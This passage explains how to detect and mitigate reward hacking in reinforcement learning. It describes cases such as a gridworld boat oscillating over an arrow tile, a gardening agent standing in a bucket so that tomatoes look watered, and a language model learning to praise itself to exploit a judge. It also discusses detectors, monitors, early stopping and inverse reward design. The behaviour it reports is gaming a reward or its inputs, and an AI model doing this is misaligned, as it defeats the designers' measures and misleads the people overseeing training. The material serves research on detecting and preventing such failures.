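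Running these policies as short scripts in the real environment is better than only scoring them on paper, because the returns then also reflect mistakes in the reward code, such as measuring a Lego brick's height at the wrong point. The scripts should cover the hardest layouts as well as the easiest. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but favoured staying hungry at the water when they were in opposite corners. If the environment is small enough, the designer can calculate the best policy under the reward directly, as the researchers did, instead of guessing which policies to try.

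In larger environments, the comparison covers only policies that someone has thought of. Nobody would have listed the NetHack policy of eating a hallucinogenic corpse and waiting for a monster to look like the Oracle, so the designer also needs a way to notice exploits during training.

### A task measure the agent never receives

The most useful precaution is to record a second measure of the task throughout training and never use it as reward. Each test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent.

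One environment is a simplified CoastRunners. A boat has to sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 per step. The hidden function measures net clockwise movement. The boat can also step back and forth over one arrow tile, earning 3 every second step. Over a 100-step episode this earns 150 − 100 = 50, the same as sailing around the track, so the agent has no incentive to prefer the track. Stepping back and forth is probably easier to learn because it involves only two tiles. A designer who scored both policies by hand would have found the tie before training.

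In another environment, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent, and the hidden function counts those that really are. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that steps into it sees every tomato as watered. If an agent visits each tomato every 20 steps, about 76% of them are watered at any time. Standing in the bucket makes all of them look watered, so actually watering them can't earn as much. This is an example of tampering with the reward function's input, as described earlier.

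Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, with 20 runs per algorithm, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn high rewards in the two environments while performing poorly on the hidden function. The boat agents moved back and forth, and the gardening agents stood in the bucket. The algorithms needed considerable tuning to earn high rewards, so a less careful experiment might have missed these exploits. The researchers built the environments to contain a loophole, so the results don't measure how often ordinary reward functions have one.

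A hidden measure can be much cruder than a reward because the agent doesn't have to learn from it. For a boat race, it would be enough to count completed laps or have a person judge 20 recorded episodes. But the measure must come from a different source than the reward. Counting wet tomatoes from what the agent sees would have given a perfect score. The designer also shouldn't add the measure to the reward once it reveals a problem, because the agent could then exploit the measure's errors too, and no independent check would be left. Even a good measure can reveal only the faults that affect it. Leike and colleagues make the same point about their environments, which can show that a problem exists but not that there is none.

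### Signs in the training record

Some failures also show up in ordinary training records. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists indicators for six categories of reward hacking. The table combines some of these with signs inferred from the cases in earlier sections. Nobody seems to have tested the inferred signs systematically.

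| Sign | Possible failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises while a separate task measure stays flat or falls | Any kind of reward hacking | Listed by Shihab and colleagues; seen in the boat and tomato gridworlds |
| Return is higher than should be possible | Farming, or an exploited bug | Listed by Shihab and colleagues; seen in SMAClite |
| Reward jumps suddenly | Tampering | Listed by Shihab and colleagues |
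| Episodes run to the time limit and one term supplies most of the reward | Farming | Inferred from CoastRunners and the robot arm |
| Episodes get much shorter but successes don't increase | Ending the episode to avoid penalties | Inferred from the crash examples |
| Speeds, forces or energy exceed physical limits | Simulator error | Inferred from the evolved swimmers; Zhou and colleagues used a similar test |
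| Successes increase but the steps they require are missing | False success check | Inferred from Minecraft and NetHack |

To see these signs, the designer has to record not just the total return but also each reward term, the length of each episode, the reason it ended and a few events that must happen for the task to be completed. If a vehicle's average episode falls from 200 steps to 40, it may have learned to reach the goal quickly or to crash, and the designer needs the reason each episode ended to tell which.

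Every sign in the table can appear when nothing is wrong. A walking robot should keep going until the time limit, and most of its reward should come from moving forward. A sudden jump in reward may mean that the agent has learned to open a door. The signs are therefore most useful for deciding which episodes a person should watch. An exploit that occurs in 10% of episodes will probably appear in a random sample of 20, but one that occurs in 1% has only an 18% chance of appearing. The designer should also watch the episodes with the highest returns, because an exploit that earns a lot of reward is most likely to show up there.

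### Automated detection

Shihab and colleagues turned their indicators into six detection programs and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three environments built to provoke reward hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3% of them to contain reward hacking. Their agreement was high, at 0.847 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Of the episodes the detectors flagged, 78.4% contained hacking (precision), and the detectors flagged 81.7% of all episodes that contained hacking (recall).

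Across the whole labelled set, these rates would mean about 375 hacking episodes found, 84 missed and 103 false alarms. Precision would be much worse if hacking were rarer. If only 2% of 10,000 episodes contained hacking, and recall and the rate of false alarms among episodes without hacking stayed the same, the detectors would find 163 of the 200 hacking episodes but also flag about 600 others, so nearly four out of five alarms would be false.

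A more basic limitation is that the detectors for the two most common categories, which made up 71% of the labelled hacking, compare the reward with the true objective, which a panel of experts had defined for each environment. Designers need such a measure to use these detectors, but if they have one, they can already see much of the problem by plotting it next to the return.

The paper's figures for all 15,247 episodes are less reliable because the detectors themselves labelled the 13,091 that the experts had not seen. An episode counted as hacking if at least three of the six detectors agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and report precision and recall only for the expert labels. Their comparison with other methods also needs caution, because they describe one competing program as trained on the 2,156 "non-hacking" episodes, although the experts had found hacking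 in more than a fifth of them.

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by planting a known fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a language model that judged answers against written criteria. The judge was not hand-coded, but the planted fault was a simple rule:

reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

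Here b is 1 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the clean score separately to see when it diverged from the reward. The trained model exploited the fault in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner if good answers early in training already had the feature, presumably because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers.

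Even with a planted fault, the step at which hacking begins depends partly on how it is defined. Wang and colleagues counted hacking as under way once the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold, and they tried 12 pairs of thresholds. In one run, the starting point ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the pair. A detector that raised an alarm at step 400 could therefore count as 43 steps early or 99 steps late.

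The results also show that the choice of task measure matters, because a failure can lower a model's score on the skill being trained without lowering its score on a general benchmark. The model that learned to praise itself fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of following instructions, the skill it was supposed to be learning, while a model trained without the fault reached 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language model as judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training.

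Studies also differ in what they count as a failed training run. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) labels a run as reward hacking if responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if correct responses fall below about 6%, half the rate before training. A run with 40% exploits and 45% correct responses would therefore not count as reward hacking. To measure what the model has really learned, the researchers test it with the loophole disabled. This is easy when they planted the loophole themselves, but it can't be done unless someone knows the loophole exists.

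### Stopping training early

If an exploit appears only late in training, the designer can stop training before the agent learns it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied when this works in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They generated many small environments, drew a true reward at random for each and mixed it with another random reward to get the written reward. Then they calculated policies ranging from random behaviour to the best policy under the written reward. In 19.3% of these experiments, the true return rose and then fell across this range.

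The explanation uses the visit counts from the theory of hackable rewards. These counts make each policy a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the written reward until it reaches the edge of what the environment allows, then continues along the edge. If the angle between the written and the true reward is less than 90°, the first stretch raises both returns. Later stretches turn further from the written reward's direction and may eventually lower the true return.

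Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the written and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in written return) / (change in visit counts) < |R| · sin θ

where |R| is the fastest rate at which the written return can rise. With θ = 30°, training stops when the return is rising at less than half the maximum rate. At that point the policy is moving more than 60° away from the written reward. The true reward could lie another 30° away on the other side, so further training might reduce the true return.

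The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In about four-fifths of the experiments the true return never fell, so stopping early could not have helped. The designer also has to know the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the agent does as badly as it would have without the rule. Visit counts are hard to calculate in large environments.

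If the designer has a hidden task measure, a simpler method is to save the policy at regular intervals and keep the version that scores best on that measure. The designer should then test the chosen version on new episodes, because the best of 100 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Neither method helps if the agent learns the exploit before it learns the task. For example, if a boat starts circling before it has ever finished a lap, there is no better earlier version to restore.

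### The written reward as evidence

The methods so far help the designer find and correct faults. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead describes an agent meant to allow for faults that nobody has found. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer presumably chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the training environment, but that reward may be meaningless anywhere else.

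The method starts with the probability that a designer who wants a certain true reward would write a particular reward function:

P(written | true) ∝ exp(β · J_true)

J_true is the true return of an agent that follows the written reward in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

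P(true | written) ∝ P(true) · exp(β · J_true) / Z

P(true) is the probability that a possible reward is the true one, before the agent sees the written reward. Z is the sum of exp(β · J_true) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z prevents a possible true reward from looking likely just because it gives a high return whatever the agent does.

Suppose the training environment contains only grass and dirt, and the agent later comes across lava. The value of lava had no effect on J_true, so the written reward provides no evidence about it. For simplicity, let the agent consider three equally likely values for crossing a lava cell: −10, 0 and 10. Each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes nine.

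| Value of the lava cell | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| 10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

An agent that maximises the average would still drive through the lava, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the agent choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. In the hardest versions, the agent had no label for lava and saw each cell only as a list of 50 noisy numbers. Another version imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In all these versions, agents that took the written reward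 literally entered the lava more often than agents that used inverse reward design. All the agents did worse when a program first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal agents did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The other agents did worse because they had to explain behaviour based on these classifications using rewards that were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, which made the inference harder.

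This caution makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, even when it would be beneficial. If the unknown cell had contained gold worth 10, the agent would still have taken the detour and earned −9 instead of 5. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers. The experiments used only reward functions that are weighted sums of features, and the method can't be expected to work if none of the reward functions under consideration is close to the true one.

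The method also depends on the written reward having worked in training. The study by Booth and colleagues suggests that this is often, but not always, the case. At least 11 of the 30 participants wrote a reward that led to the right behaviour in the easy layout but not in the hardest one, the kind of error inverse reward design is meant for. Five wrote a reward that was wrong even in the easy layout. The agent would then treat the bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. An agent trained on the CoastRunners score would likewise conclude that circling in the lagoon was probably intended.

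Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the agent's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding when to question the designer. In the example, the agent would need to ask only about the lava, because its value is the only one that affects which route is better.
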